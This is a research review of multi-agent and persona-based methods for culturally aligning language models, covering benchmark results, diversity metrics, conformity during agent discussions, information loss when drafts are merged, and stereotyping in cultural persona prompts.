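A continent is a very broad identity for an agent. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, base each agent on a real person who took part in the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs and values. Their system, OG-MAR, predicts how a particular individual would answer a question. It works in four steps:

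1. A search finds five survey respondents who resemble the individual in characteristics such as age and education.
2. The system retrieves summaries of their values, along with relevant links from an ontology, a map of how values on different topics relate to one another.
3. Five agents answer the question, each as one of the respondents.
4. A judgement agent chooses the final answer, giving more weight to agents that resemble the individual and to reasoning that fits the ontology.

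The agents' profiles come from the World Values Survey, but the tests use six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Africa and Latin America. The system therefore cannot score well by retrieving the answers it has to predict. The researchers reduced the answers to two-way choices such as agree or disagree.

They also ran a comparison in which a single judgement agent received the same profiles, value summaries and ontology links but answered directly, without separate agents. The tests by Mushtaq and colleagues lacked this comparison.

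| Backbone | Plain model | One agent, same material | Full OG-MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 49.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 47.4% | 56.3% | 63.2% |

Using separate agents instead of a single agent raised the average score for all four backbone models, by between 0.2 and 7 points. This is some of the best evidence for separate drafting, because the single agent had the same material. But the gain was close to zero with GPT-4o mini, where nearly all the improvement over the plain model came from the added material. The single agent also did better on the American survey with all four backbone models.

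Accuracy of 57 to 63 per cent on two-way questions is also modest. A random guess would be right about half the time, and always giving the region's more common answer would do better on questions where most people agree. Seo and colleagues did not test this second approach. Qwen's accuracy on the Chinese survey rose from 27 to 52 per cent, which took it from systematically wrong to roughly chance. Some errors are unavoidable because people of the same age and education often disagree.

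OG-MAR was most accurate with five respondent agents on all four backbone models, and using ten lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The researchers chose five after seeing these results on the same surveys, so the reported scores may be slightly too high. OG-MAR also used more text per question than any method they compared it with.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) builds personas from survey averages instead of individual respondents. Each country gets a young, a middle-aged and an older persona, plus one for the whole population. A program fills ten slots in a fixed template according to each group's average answers. This makes the personas traceable to data, but an average persona may resemble few actual people.

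The information a survey has already recorded about someone also limits what a persona can predict about them. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that personas came closest to human answers on family, politics and religion, where background facts and earlier answers are informative. They did worse on leisure, personality and social integration. Personas that retrieved a person's relevant earlier answers usually came closest. A cultural agent given only a country label has much less information on which to base its predictions.

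### Disagreement within a country

When one agent represents a whole group, its answer can hide disagreement within that group. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to preserve this disagreement in *Demographic Pluralism*. For each question, a model selects the characteristics likely to matter, always including age and gender and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. The system combines these into groups, such as older Muslim women with a secondary education, and removes unlikely combinations. It then writes several different perspectives for each group, predicts an answer distribution from each, and averages the distributions within groups and then across them. It needs no survey answers for training.

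The test covered 2,088 questions and 131 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. Unlike in the scores above, a lower distance is better:

| Backbone | Country named in the prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

With Mistral, Modular Pluralism did slightly worse than a single prompt naming the country, so community agents are not always an improvement. Demographic Pluralism did best with every underlying model, but its results depended heavily on the number of perspectives per group. On the questions for which the researchers could also check individual groups, using only one perspective per group raised the distance from 0.211 to 0.314 with Qwen2.5. A panel with one Islamic agent and one African agent has the same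 limitation, because each group gets only one perspective.

Part of the improvement could come from averaging, since spreading probability more evenly raises scores on this kind of measure. Wu and colleagues partly address this concern. The gains were largest in the 57 per cent of country–question pairs where no option had the support of more than 60 per cent of people. Where a country had a clear majority, the system's predictions were about as concentrated as those of the other methods. The system also did better on the less popular options, which indicates that it was not simply spreading probability at random. A comparison with equal probabilities for every option would still have been useful.

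Giving every group equal weight predicted national opinion slightly better than weighting groups by size, which casts some doubt on the idea that the system works by reproducing the make-up of the population. The researchers found that the system tended to be less accurate about larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to its worst predictions. Equal weights therefore compensate for errors in these models, and the result is no reason to think that groups should count equally in a fair answer.

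Demographic Pluralism also did not always beat methods that learn from survey answers. It did better with three of the four backbones, but when the researchers trained Mistral on some of the questions and tested it on others, its distance was 0.217, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. Where good survey data exist, using them may be simpler than simulating a population, depending on the model.

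### A score without human answers

"Alignment" does not always mean agreement with people's answers. *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system raised "cultural alignment" from 0.208 to 0.820, but the study did not compare the system's answers with those of any people.

The system has an expert agent for each of 20 countries. It turns the user's profile and the question's topics into lists of numbers and selects up to five experts whose descriptions are closest. A composer agent then combines their answers. Experts for the United States, Vietnam, India, Thailand and China gave full answers to a question about neighbours who use drugs. Only the German expert gave a full answer to a question about trust in television, which the system rated as less sensitive, and four others added brief remarks.

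The alignment score is the share of expert responses that come from cultures on a list of relevant regions. Another agent in the system, the planner, draws up that list. If the planner lists Germany and India and the system consults experts for Germany, India and Japan, the score is two-thirds, whatever the experts write. The score therefore measures how well the system's choice of experts matches the planner's list. The plain model had no experts to consult, so its low score is unsurprising. Across the test questions, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of experts that responded.

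The average response time rose from 5.8 to 44.9 seconds, a substantial slowdown for an improvement that nobody has checked against human answers. Consulting agents only when they are relevant is still sensible, and it avoids giving every culture a paragraph on every question. The system already draws on the World Values Survey, so Feng and colleagues could test whether the selected experts predict actual survey answers better than five chosen at random.

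### Debates about etiquette without cultural identities

Most of these systems give their agents identities, so it is hard to tell whether any gain comes from the identities or from having several agents. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) removed the identities and used different backbone models instead.

One study tested seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in all 21 possible pairs, on NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models must decide whether a character's behavior is socially acceptable in the story's country, answering yes, no or neither. The two models in each pair answer independently, comment on each other's answers and answer again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the exchange and decides.

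| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, no norm supplied | 48.6% |
| One small model, with the relevant norm | 66.9% |
| One small model that reviews its own answer, with the norm | 68.9% |
| Two small models debate, with disagreements settled at random | 71.8% |
| Two small models debate, with disagreements settled by the 27B model | 76.3% |
| The 27B model alone, with the norm | 79.2% |

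The largest gain, 18 points, came from telling the model the relevant norm. All the debates included the norm, so they mainly tested whether models could apply a stated rule to a story. A cultural agent answering an open question usually has to recall the norm first. Supplying the norm also did the most to even out accuracy between cultures. It raised average accuracy across groups of countries from 90.5 to 96.0 per cent of the figure for English-speaking countries, and debate raised it further to 97.2 per cent.

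The claim that small models can match a much larger one through debate is based on two pairs that reached 79.7 per cent, but the larger model was part of the system that produced those scores. It was instructed to rely only on the debate but was also given the story and the norm, and on average it accounted for about half of the gain over a single small model. The claim has some support from a result that didn't depend on the larger model. After debating EXAONE-3, SeaLLM-3 scored 79.5 per cent on its own final answers. However, this was the best of 42 such results in the standard debates, and EXAONE-3 scored only 64.9 per cent in the same debate, so a user would have needed to know which of the two to trust.

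The models had no assigned cultures, so the gains must have another explanation, possibly the models' different backbones. If a system could always pick the right answer when either model had initially given it, average accuracy would be 81.9 per cent, so the models made some different mistakes. They also shared many, because the same system would reach about 89 per cent if the models had these accuracies but fully independent errors.

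Ki and colleagues did not pair any model with itself, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of getting a second opinion. The closest comparison is with self-review. For Llama 3 and Gemma 2, one of the two best pairs, two rounds of self-review took about as long as a debate and gave an average accuracy of 71.0 per cent. Their debate gave 71.4 per cent when disagreements were settled at random and 79.7 per cent when the larger model decided. For this pair, debating a different model added almost nothing over self-review, while letting the larger model settle disagreements added about 8 points.

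Seo and colleagues also tried this debate method on their six surveys. It improved on the plain model by about 1 point with each of three backbones and 8 points with EXAONE 3.5. They list the results separately for each backbone, which suggests that each model debated another copy of itself. If so, a gain does not require mixing backbones, although predicting survey answers is a different task from judging etiquette. A proper test would compare pairs with the same or different backbones, each with and without cultural personas, using the same arbiter throughout.

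### What national answers leave out

A panel can match national opinion perfectly and still leave out a minority's view. The figure of 67 per cent for New Zealand does not show whether Māori respondents answered differently from others. Small groups may not appear in the data at all, a limitation that *ACE-Align* (2026) acknowledges for its own survey-based method. There may therefore be no survey answers with which to test a panel's Indigenous agent.

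Wu and colleagues used individual survey responses to check 79 per cent of the groups their system had modelled. With Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for whole countries, so some errors cancelled out in the national figures. The remaining groups were in 17 countries without public data on individual respondents.

An agent can also match a group's average by relying on stereotypes. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to average survey answers. The models whose unprompted answers were furthest from people's gained the most. The paper attributes larger models' advantage to more precise use of demographic stereotypes, not to better cultural knowledge. An agent that always gives the typical answer for older rural women may predict their average well while misrepresenting many of them. Even if every agent matches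 its country, the panel may contain little disagreement, so *Beyond Alignment* (2026) measures the differences between agents separately.

Survey answers also go out of date. The most recent World Values Survey answers that Wedgwood and colleagues used to test GPT-5.4 date from 2017 to 2022. If opinion in a country has changed since then, a model that correctly reflects the change will score lower because of it.

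What people do can also differ from what they consider proper. *Whose Norms?* (2026) therefore asks, for each situation, both what the respondent would do and what most people would consider appropriate. A guest may refuse a second helping, for example, while believing that most people expect guests to accept. NormAd-ETI tests only the norm, while many survey questions ask only for the respondent's own view. An agent instructed to answer "as a person from Jordan" could reasonably give either the norm or a personal view.

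These tests do not score reasons, which is their most serious gap for a panel meant to bring traditions together. If one person chooses freedom over equality because they distrust the state and another because they belong to a religious minority, the survey records the same answer. On the question about sacrificing individual rights, a panel could predict exactly how many Jordanians would say yes without mentioning al-Ghazali's conditions. In the New Zealand example, the European agent's objection that people need not choose between freedom and equality may have been the most useful contribution to a discussion, but in the survey test it counted as a prediction that New Zealanders would answer "don't know".

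## Measurements of whether the agents' differences survive discussion and merging

Agents that match their own countries fairly well can still give much the same answers as one another, so researchers have begun to measure how much the agents differ before and after they see each other's answers. Separate research examines what language models leave out when they merge several texts into one.

### Differences before any discussion

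In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues call this distance value diversity. They assigned five agents to Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and had each answer 223 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. The persona prompt only named the country and asked for answers based on its typical values. The options for each question run in order, for example from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so the researchers could number them and subtract one agent's answer from another's. The distance between agents x and y is:

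D(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₂₂₃ − y₂₂₃)²] / √[Δ₁² + … + Δ₂₂₃²]

Here Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k, which is 3 for a question with four options. Value diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100.

Suppose two agents answer four questions with four options each. The Brazilian agent chooses options 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the Chinese agent chooses 2, 2, 2 and 3. The differences are 1, 0, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 6. The largest possible total is 4 × 9 = 36, so the distance is √6 / √36 = 0.41, or 41 on the 0-to-100 scale. Because the differences are squared, a two-step difference counts as much as four one-step differences. A ten-option question can also affect the result far more than a four-option one.

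For comparison, the researchers applied the same formula to the most common human answer in each country. These are some of the results when all five agents shared a backbone model:

| Source of the answers | Value diversity |
|---|---|
| People (most common answer in each country) | 44.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 |
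| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.44 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 18 backbones but was still 8 points below the human figure. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 mini and slightly lower than GPT-4o mini, so a more capable model does not necessarily produce more varied cultural agents. Choosing different countries helped little. With three newer backbones, the researchers tried all 11,628 groups of five from 19 countries, and the most varied group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the backbone.

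Some of the measured distance is random, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. To estimate how much, the researchers assigned all five agents to China. The distances between these agents ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 across nine backbone models. If the random variation is independent of the assigned country, the squared score is the sum of the squared noise and the squared underlying diversity. A score of 30 with noise of 10 therefore implies an underlying diversity of about 28 (√(900 − 100)), rather than the 20 that simple subtraction would give. The agents are somewhat more alike than their scores in the table imply, but noise doesn't account for most of their differences.

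The human figure has a different limitation because it represents each country only by its most common answer. If 51 per cent of Brazilians say yes to a question and 51 per cent of Mexicans say no, the formula treats the two countries as complete opposites. It also ignores disagreement within each country. The human figure, 44.07, is a reasonable target for agents instructed to give typical answers, but a poor estimate of how much people in the five countries differ.

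A higher diversity score is not always better, either, since agents that chose at random would score about 53 on four-option questions and 45 on ten-option ones, which is more than people do. A diversity score therefore needs to be read alongside a cultural alignment score. Across the 18 backbones, the correlation between the two was −0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.37. With so few backbones, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Grok 3's agents matched their countries well but resembled each other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the most varied but matched their countries less well. Gemini's lead in diversity may come partly from its agents making different mistakes.

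More detailed personas may produce more variety. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes agents built from clusters of real survey respondents, with each cluster's main considerations written into the prompt. On that study's scale, which differs from Xu and colleagues', the personas raised diversity before discussion from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with about 18.8 for people. This result suggests that agents sound alike partly because their prompts lack detail.

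### What changes when agents read each other

In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, an early experiment with GPT-3.5, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) put agents with national personas into groups of five to discuss international relations. Each agent answered a survey question alone before and after the discussion. Comparing these private answers with what the agents told the group showed that some agents changed their answers, while others went along with the group and later returned to their original view. The agent that spoke first had an outsized influence on the group's decision, but it often dropped its own private answer before anyone else had spoken, after seeing only who the other participants were.

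The personas were also unstable. In 3.12 per cent of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality other than its own, usually because the previous message had mentioned that nationality. After the debates, 15.59 per cent of the agents' private opinions matched neither their earlier answers nor anything said in the discussion. Both problems were less common when the agents were told to collaborate instead of debate (0.26 and 8.85 per cent).

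GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. But one result still matters for designing such studies. In groups where all five agents started with the same answer, 29 per cent of agents gave a different one after the discussion. They had no dissenters to conform to, so comparing answers before and after is not enough to measure peer influence.

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, ran every group twice. In one version, 25 agents with different roles and starting positions discussed a contested topic for ten rounds. In the other, the same agents wrote for ten rounds but saw only their own earlier text. A separate model then rated each agent's position. The variance among the solitary agents' positions fell by 44 per cent on average, so much of the convergence that would be attributed to discussion without this comparison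 happens without any discussion. Discussion added to the convergence, with the groups ending with less variance than the solitary agents in 98 of 108 comparisons.

The groups did not usually compromise. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a position ended up on the same side, although the starting positions were evenly balanced. All the agents ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and agents on stronger models may hold their positions better.

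Xu and colleagues tested larger models, with much less contact between agents. Before answering each survey question again, an agent saw which options the other four had chosen, with their cultures labelled. Diversity fell for every model tested, by 1.27 points on average. Over five rounds, diversity stayed near its new level for Claude Opus 4.7, kept falling for many of the others, and recovered for none. Agents also matched their countries slightly better after the first round, so an alignment test would not have detected the loss of diversity.

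A loss of 1.27 points is small compared with the initial gap of 8 to 24 points between the agents and people, so on this measure most of the shortfall in diversity existed before the agents had any contact. Some of the loss may come from answering twice, because the study had no comparison in which agents did so alone. But the agents saw only chosen options and no arguments, which gave them no new reasons to change their answers. Full drafts might influence them more, and with better justification.

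Longer exchanges between agents can remove almost all disagreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94 to 99 per cent of initially divided groups were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36 per cent when the agents only reflected on their own answers. Groups of three that began split two to one and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer on 73 to 83 per cent of questions. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on a small Llama model ended 362 debates with very similar positions, although nobody had asked them to reach a consensus.

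Agents sometimes improve their answers by converging. When Ki and colleagues had models debate etiquette, accuracy rose most on stories whose right answer was "neither", because the models corrected their initial mistakes. In the invented panel on individual rights, the Western liberal agent improved its draft by adopting the Islamic condition that a danger must be certain, though a distance score would count this as a loss of diversity.

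In its test of survey-based personas, *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that discussion brought the agents closer on which considerations mattered but left their preferences about as far apart as before. People who deliberated on the same kind of topic moved closer on both. The paper counts the agents' pattern as a failure to deliberate as people do, but it would be a fairly good outcome for a panel meant to preserve disagreement. The result comes from a pilot with 60 discussions.

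### Conformity and compromise

Whether an agent adopts other agents' answers may depend on how those agents are labelled. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the unanimous wrong answer of seven supposed participants. With no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. This rate rose to 16.7 per cent when labels placed the participants in the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when labels placed them in another group. Even with the arbitrary labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green", the models switched to the other group's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time.

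The experiment did not include cultural labels, but it gives designers reason to worry that headings such as "Islamic draft" and "Western draft" might lead an agent to discount a good argument. When the model's own group was wrong, a single right answer from a member of the other group could also backfire, with conformity to the wrong answer rising to 21.4 per cent. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found that how often one agent adopts another's position also varies with the personas involved, so a panel might give some traditions more influence than others without being told to.

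Agents also tend to compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents tasks such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent had the experts' reasoning about every item. Even when the researchers told the team which agent this was, the team's ranking had about 82 per cent more error than the informed agent's. The other agents often proposed a middle position instead of deferring to the informed agent. Teams that compromised more did worse, and the problem grew with team size.

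The paper's most quoted figures, losses of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent on difficult test questions, compare ordinary teams with a hypothetical system that always picks an agent with the right answer if there is one, rather than with the best single model. On the hardest test, the team scored 28 per cent, the hypothetical system 47.5 and the best single model 29. When the researchers told the team which agent had the most expertise on each question, it scored 36 per cent. Teams therefore fail to use some of their agents' knowledge, but they are not always worse than one good model.

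Compromise within a panel can damage a precise idea. Suppose the Islamic agent has retrieved the jurist al-Ghazali's condition that the danger must be certain, and two other agents write that it should be likely. A reasonable-sounding compromise such as "fairly certain" would match none of the three drafts and would misstate al-Ghazali's condition. Compromise can also limit the harm from bad advice. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the team, the final ranking got only slightly worse, because the other agents diluted the saboteur's advice.

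### What gets lost in the merge

Even if the drafts remain distinct, one synthesising agent decides what reaches the reader. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that when all information passes through a central agent, the outcome depends heavily on that agent's competence. A mistake in one draft may be harmless, but no later step can correct a mistake in the merge unless the designer adds one.

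The merging instruction can itself remove disagreement. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) includes an instruction to omit a claim, or mark it as uncertain, if the drafts disagree about it and do not contain enough information to settle it. *CoT-based Synthesizer* (2025) includes a prompt with the advice that the most frequent response is usually correct. Both make sense for questions with a right answer. On the question about sacrificing rights, the first could lead the merging model to omit whatever the traditions dispute, and the second could lead it to treat a view as correct because two drafts are similar.

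The closest evidence on how models merge conflicting views comes from summaries of public comments and news. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions that Americans had written about ten topics, such as health insurance and tipping. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, compared with 0.001 lower for randomly chosen opinions. All 18 models showed the gap. It also appeared when people said they held a minority view, and on tariffs it reached 0.08 for some models.

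These gaps are consistent but modest. A gap of 0.036 is about half the difference in overall quality between the best and worst summarisers, which was about 0.07. It is also hard to say how large the gap should be, because a short summary that gave every view space in proportion to its supporters would represent rare opinions less fully than common ones. The study shows that people with unusual views find less of their opinions in a summary, but it doesn't show that the models gave those views less than their share. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) argues that a summariser needs an explicit rule for conflicting opinions, because a summary can resemble its sources in meaning and still suppress minority views.

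A panel has far fewer inputs, which makes their order more important. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Ma presented each set in all six possible orders and asked for a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the overviews were on average 0.02 to 0.04 closer to whichever article came first. Two other measures, of shared wording and factual support, showed no reliable effect, so the effect is small and may depend on the measure used.

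*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of 500 or 1,000 short comments had no consistent effect for the two models it checked. This is compatible with Ma's result, because one comment among a thousand has little influence wherever it appears. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compared the budgets that individual agents wanted with the one their group adopted after discussion, and found that agents who spoke later had more influence. A designer therefore cannot fix the problem by always putting the weakest tradition first.

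### Agreement in words only

A merged answer can also overstate agreement by assuming that agents who use the same words hold the same view. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. They grouped 41,300 posts by topic and style, built a persona from each of five groups, and had the personas discuss whether an agent should act without explicit permission. A human moderator interrupted three times, first to present a concrete case, then to ask for a specific rule, and then to make the personas choose between an agent that always waits and one that acts freely.

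Four personas answered the last question, and three of them chose to wait, for different reasons. A trader persona cited risk and strategy, a "loyal companion" cited trust within the group, and an "existentialist" cited personal meaning and deliberate action. The researchers conclude that these positions would not lead to compatible behaviour in practice.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin because it comes from one nine-turn discussion, and the researchers judged the differences largely by how similar the texts were. Rawls and Taylor also hoped that people with different reasons would agree on the same rule, and a panel should welcome that outcome. It is a problem only when the agents use the same words for different rules.

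This could happen in the quarantine example. The Western liberal and African communitarian agents might both write that residents "must have a hearing". In the liberal draft, this could mean a court appeal a week after the quarantine starts, while in the communitarian draft it means a discussion with the residents before anyone decides. Officials who close off a district overnight and allow appeals later would satisfy the liberal draft but violate the communitarian one. If a synthesising agent reports that the two agree on a fair hearing, it hides the most important difference between them.

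The moderator's questions suggest that a designer can check for differences before the merge by asking each agent for a verdict on a borderline case. If the agents apply their shared principle differently, the merged answer should report the disagreement rather than a consensus. In the Moltbook discussion, the personas' messages were most alike just after the concrete case (a similarity of 0.854) and least alike at the end, after the forced choice (0.601), so one case may not be enough to expose the differences.

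### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest way to preserve the agents' differences is to save what each agent wrote before it saw the others' answers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that when agents gave in to a wrong majority, researchers could still detect a premise of the correct answer in the models' internal activity. An agent's final statement can therefore leave out relevant information that the model has processed, though this does not show that the agent still believed the premise. Reading a saved draft is much easier than recovering that information from inside the model.

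Privacy during the discussion helps less. Fadel and colleagues tried three methods: letting each agent give a private reply alongside its public one, balancing the order of opposing arguments, and making agents reason from their own roles. Each method kept more variance than ordinary discussion in 65 to 84 of 108 runs, but they mostly delayed the collapse by about one round, and none prevented it. Two of the methods also used the scoring model during the discussion, which may have inflated their results.

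If most methods only delay the loss of differences between agents, stopping the discussion early is an alternative that takes less computation. Tan and colleagues' no-bias rate fell when discussion went from two rounds to three, which also supports stopping early, though the result comes from a single run. One exchange is enough for an agent to answer an objection or adopt a condition from another agent, and further rounds are justified only if there is some evidence that they improve the drafts.

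**Mixed backbones.** Xu and colleagues calculated the diversity of all 1.89 million ways to assign their 18 backbones to five countries. The best combination scored only 1.65 points above the best single backbone, and even that gain may be overstated, because the top result from so many combinations is probably due partly to luck. Another combination scored 3.18 points above a comparable single backbone and also matched the countries slightly better.

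Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, found a much larger effect. Seven agents with assigned values, such as security or simplicity, read a debate about public policy and ranked three options without seeing each other's rankings. Their first choices clustered less on one option when each agent used a different small model than when all of them used the same model. An index of this clustering fell from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent on child welfare and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent on housing. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from their baselines. Sela's was one ordinary model, whereas the other study's gain of 1.65 points was over the most diverse of 18 models.

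Some of Sela's added disagreement came from the models rather than the values. Three agents with the same instruction to prioritise security behaved quite differently. When a stronger model checked whether each agent's reasoning fitted its assigned value, one of the three scored about 0.97 and another about 0.59. Giving more weight to agents with higher scores reduced clustering on child welfare but slightly increased it on housing. Designers who mix backbone models should therefore check whether each agent still represents its tradition, because an agent that doesn't follow its assigned values also makes a panel look diverse.

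*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) supports mixing for a different reason. If all the agents share a slight bias and tend to conform, the group can become stuck in that bias, and using different agents makes this less likely. For a panel whose agents all lean towards Western answers, avoiding that may matter more than gaining a few points of diversity.

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that discussion improved accuracy more when agents were told not to withhold disagreement. Asking agents to reason first is less dependable. It halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, but Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped more with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, agents were more likely to adopt an answer they had stated and less likely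 to reconsider in favour of a minority. Reasoning may help an agent resist a wrong majority but also make it harder for a minority to persuade others.

Minority views are worth keeping even on factual questions. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents split two to one on 39.1 per cent of questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5 per cent of those cases. Letting a language model decide when to overrule the majority lowered accuracy by 1.37 points, while using a program trained on records of the debates raised it by 1.71. It is therefore risky to let a synthesising agent decide which dissenters to believe. Questions of value have no answer key for training such a program, so it is safer to report the dissent.

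*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that agents lost important facts as well as differences of opinion while they converged, and proposes shared records of evidence and caveats. Applied to the quarantine, an invented record might look like this:

| Condition | Islamic agent | Western liberal agent | African communitarian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is certain | Required in first draft | Adopted after reading the Islamic draft | Not discussed |
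| The measure is temporary | Not discussed | Required in first draft | Not discussed |
| Residents have a hearing | Not discussed | Court appeal afterwards | Discussion beforehand |

The record shows that support for certainty started with one agent and spread. This is weaker evidence of convergence between traditions than two independent drafts would be. The record also separates the two meanings of a hearing and, like any report of separate positions, avoids the discursive dilemma. But a model would probably have to fill it in, and could misread a draft as easily as when writing a summary.

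A designer can also select passages from the drafts instead of having a model rewrite them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for selecting public comments. One rule requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of participants, which prevents a large group from taking every place. The rule can still select two opinions that make the same point, and a panel with one agent per tradition has no participants to count. But quoting a passage from each draft would at least prevent the synthesising agent from softening the wording of those passages.

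None of these methods removes the effect of order on the merge, but that effect is easy to test. Three drafts have only six possible orders, so a designer can run the merge once in each order and check which conditions in the record appear in every version.

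## Audits of cultural personas for stereotyping

A panel can preserve its agents' differences through discussion and merging but still mislead readers if those differences are stereotypes. Researchers began auditing language models for stereotyped personas before anyone had built a panel, and their methods also work for cultural agents.

### What counts as a stereotype

Stereotyping means presenting a varied group or tradition as if its members shared a few fixed traits or views. It is easy to confuse with an ordinary mistake or a fair generalisation. Suppose a survey finds that 60 per cent of people in country A and 45 per cent in country B think respect for elders matters more than independence. An agent could then make any of these statements:

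| Statement | What it is |
|---|---|
| Most people in A put respect for elders first, though four in ten do not. | Fair generalisation |
| Most people in B put respect for elders first. | Factual error |
| Nearly everyone in A puts respect for elders first, and hardly anyone in B does. | Exaggeration of a real difference |
| People from A defer to their elders, so an engineer from A will accept an older manager's plan. | Stereotyping |

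One kind of stereotyping applies an accurate group average to an individual, even though the average is weak evidence about that person. Exaggerated differences between groups are easier to measure, because researchers can compare the gap between two agents with the gap between the two populations they represent.

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) defines stereotypes more narrowly, as traits that people broadly associate with a group "in ways that reify existing social hierarchies", that is, make them look natural. Under this definition, praising Black women for their resilience can be a stereotype, but calling the Dutch rational hardly is. The broader definition suits panels better because a panel can also oversimplify Western thought, but the narrower one helps explain why some stereotypes do more harm than others.

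### What the persona prompts contain

The Islamic agent built by Mushtaq and colleagues represents values "centered on faith, morality, and justice". Its prompt names the Quran, the Hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) and one scholar, al-Ghazali. The prompt also tells the agent to avoid irrelevant cultural references on technical subjects, which is sensible because it should keep scripture out of an answer about bridge design. But nothing in the prompt indicates that Muslims disagree with one another.

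WorldView-Bench briefly describes each cultural category. The Islamic description closely matches the Islamic agent's prompt, so the other descriptions are probably a fair guide to the other agents' instructions. Mushtaq and colleagues associate the West with individualism, democracy and human rights, and name Locke and Kant. The Western description is also the only one that includes rationalism. They describe African thought in terms of community, oral tradition and Ubuntu, and Indigenous thought in terms of spiritual connections to nature.

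The "Eastern" category stands for collectivism, harmony and respect for tradition, drawn from Confucianism, Taoism and Buddhism. But Confucian officials attacked Buddhist monks for abandoning their families, and the Taoist classic *Zhuangzi* mocks Confucian ritual. It is easiest for an agent representing all three traditions to repeat what they share. Mushtaq and colleagues call their classification practical but not exhaustive, which is fair, but adding more categories would not restore the disagreements within each one.

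Tan and colleagues give each agent a biography and a list of values:

| Agent | Biography | Listed values |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Urban planner in Amsterdam, 29 | Individual rights, freedom, rational analysis, utilitarianism |
| East Asian | Computer science student from Guangzhou, 22 | Social harmony, collective well-being, filial piety, face-saving |
| African | Community health worker in Nairobi, 30 | Community, Ubuntu, collective responsibility, respect for elders |
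| Middle Eastern | Owner of a small catering business in Amman, 32 | Family honour, tradition, religious duty, hospitality |
| South Asian | Manufacturing engineer in Chennai, 27 | Dharma (moral duty), karma, spiritual growth, respect for hierarchy |

The personas have individual biographies, but their value lists are stereotyped. Only the planner's list includes "rational analysis", although the engineer, the computer scientist and the health worker presumably all analyse evidence in their jobs. Hers is also the only list that includes individual rights and freedom. The health worker speaks Swahili and English, but her list includes Ubuntu, a term from the languages of southern Africa.

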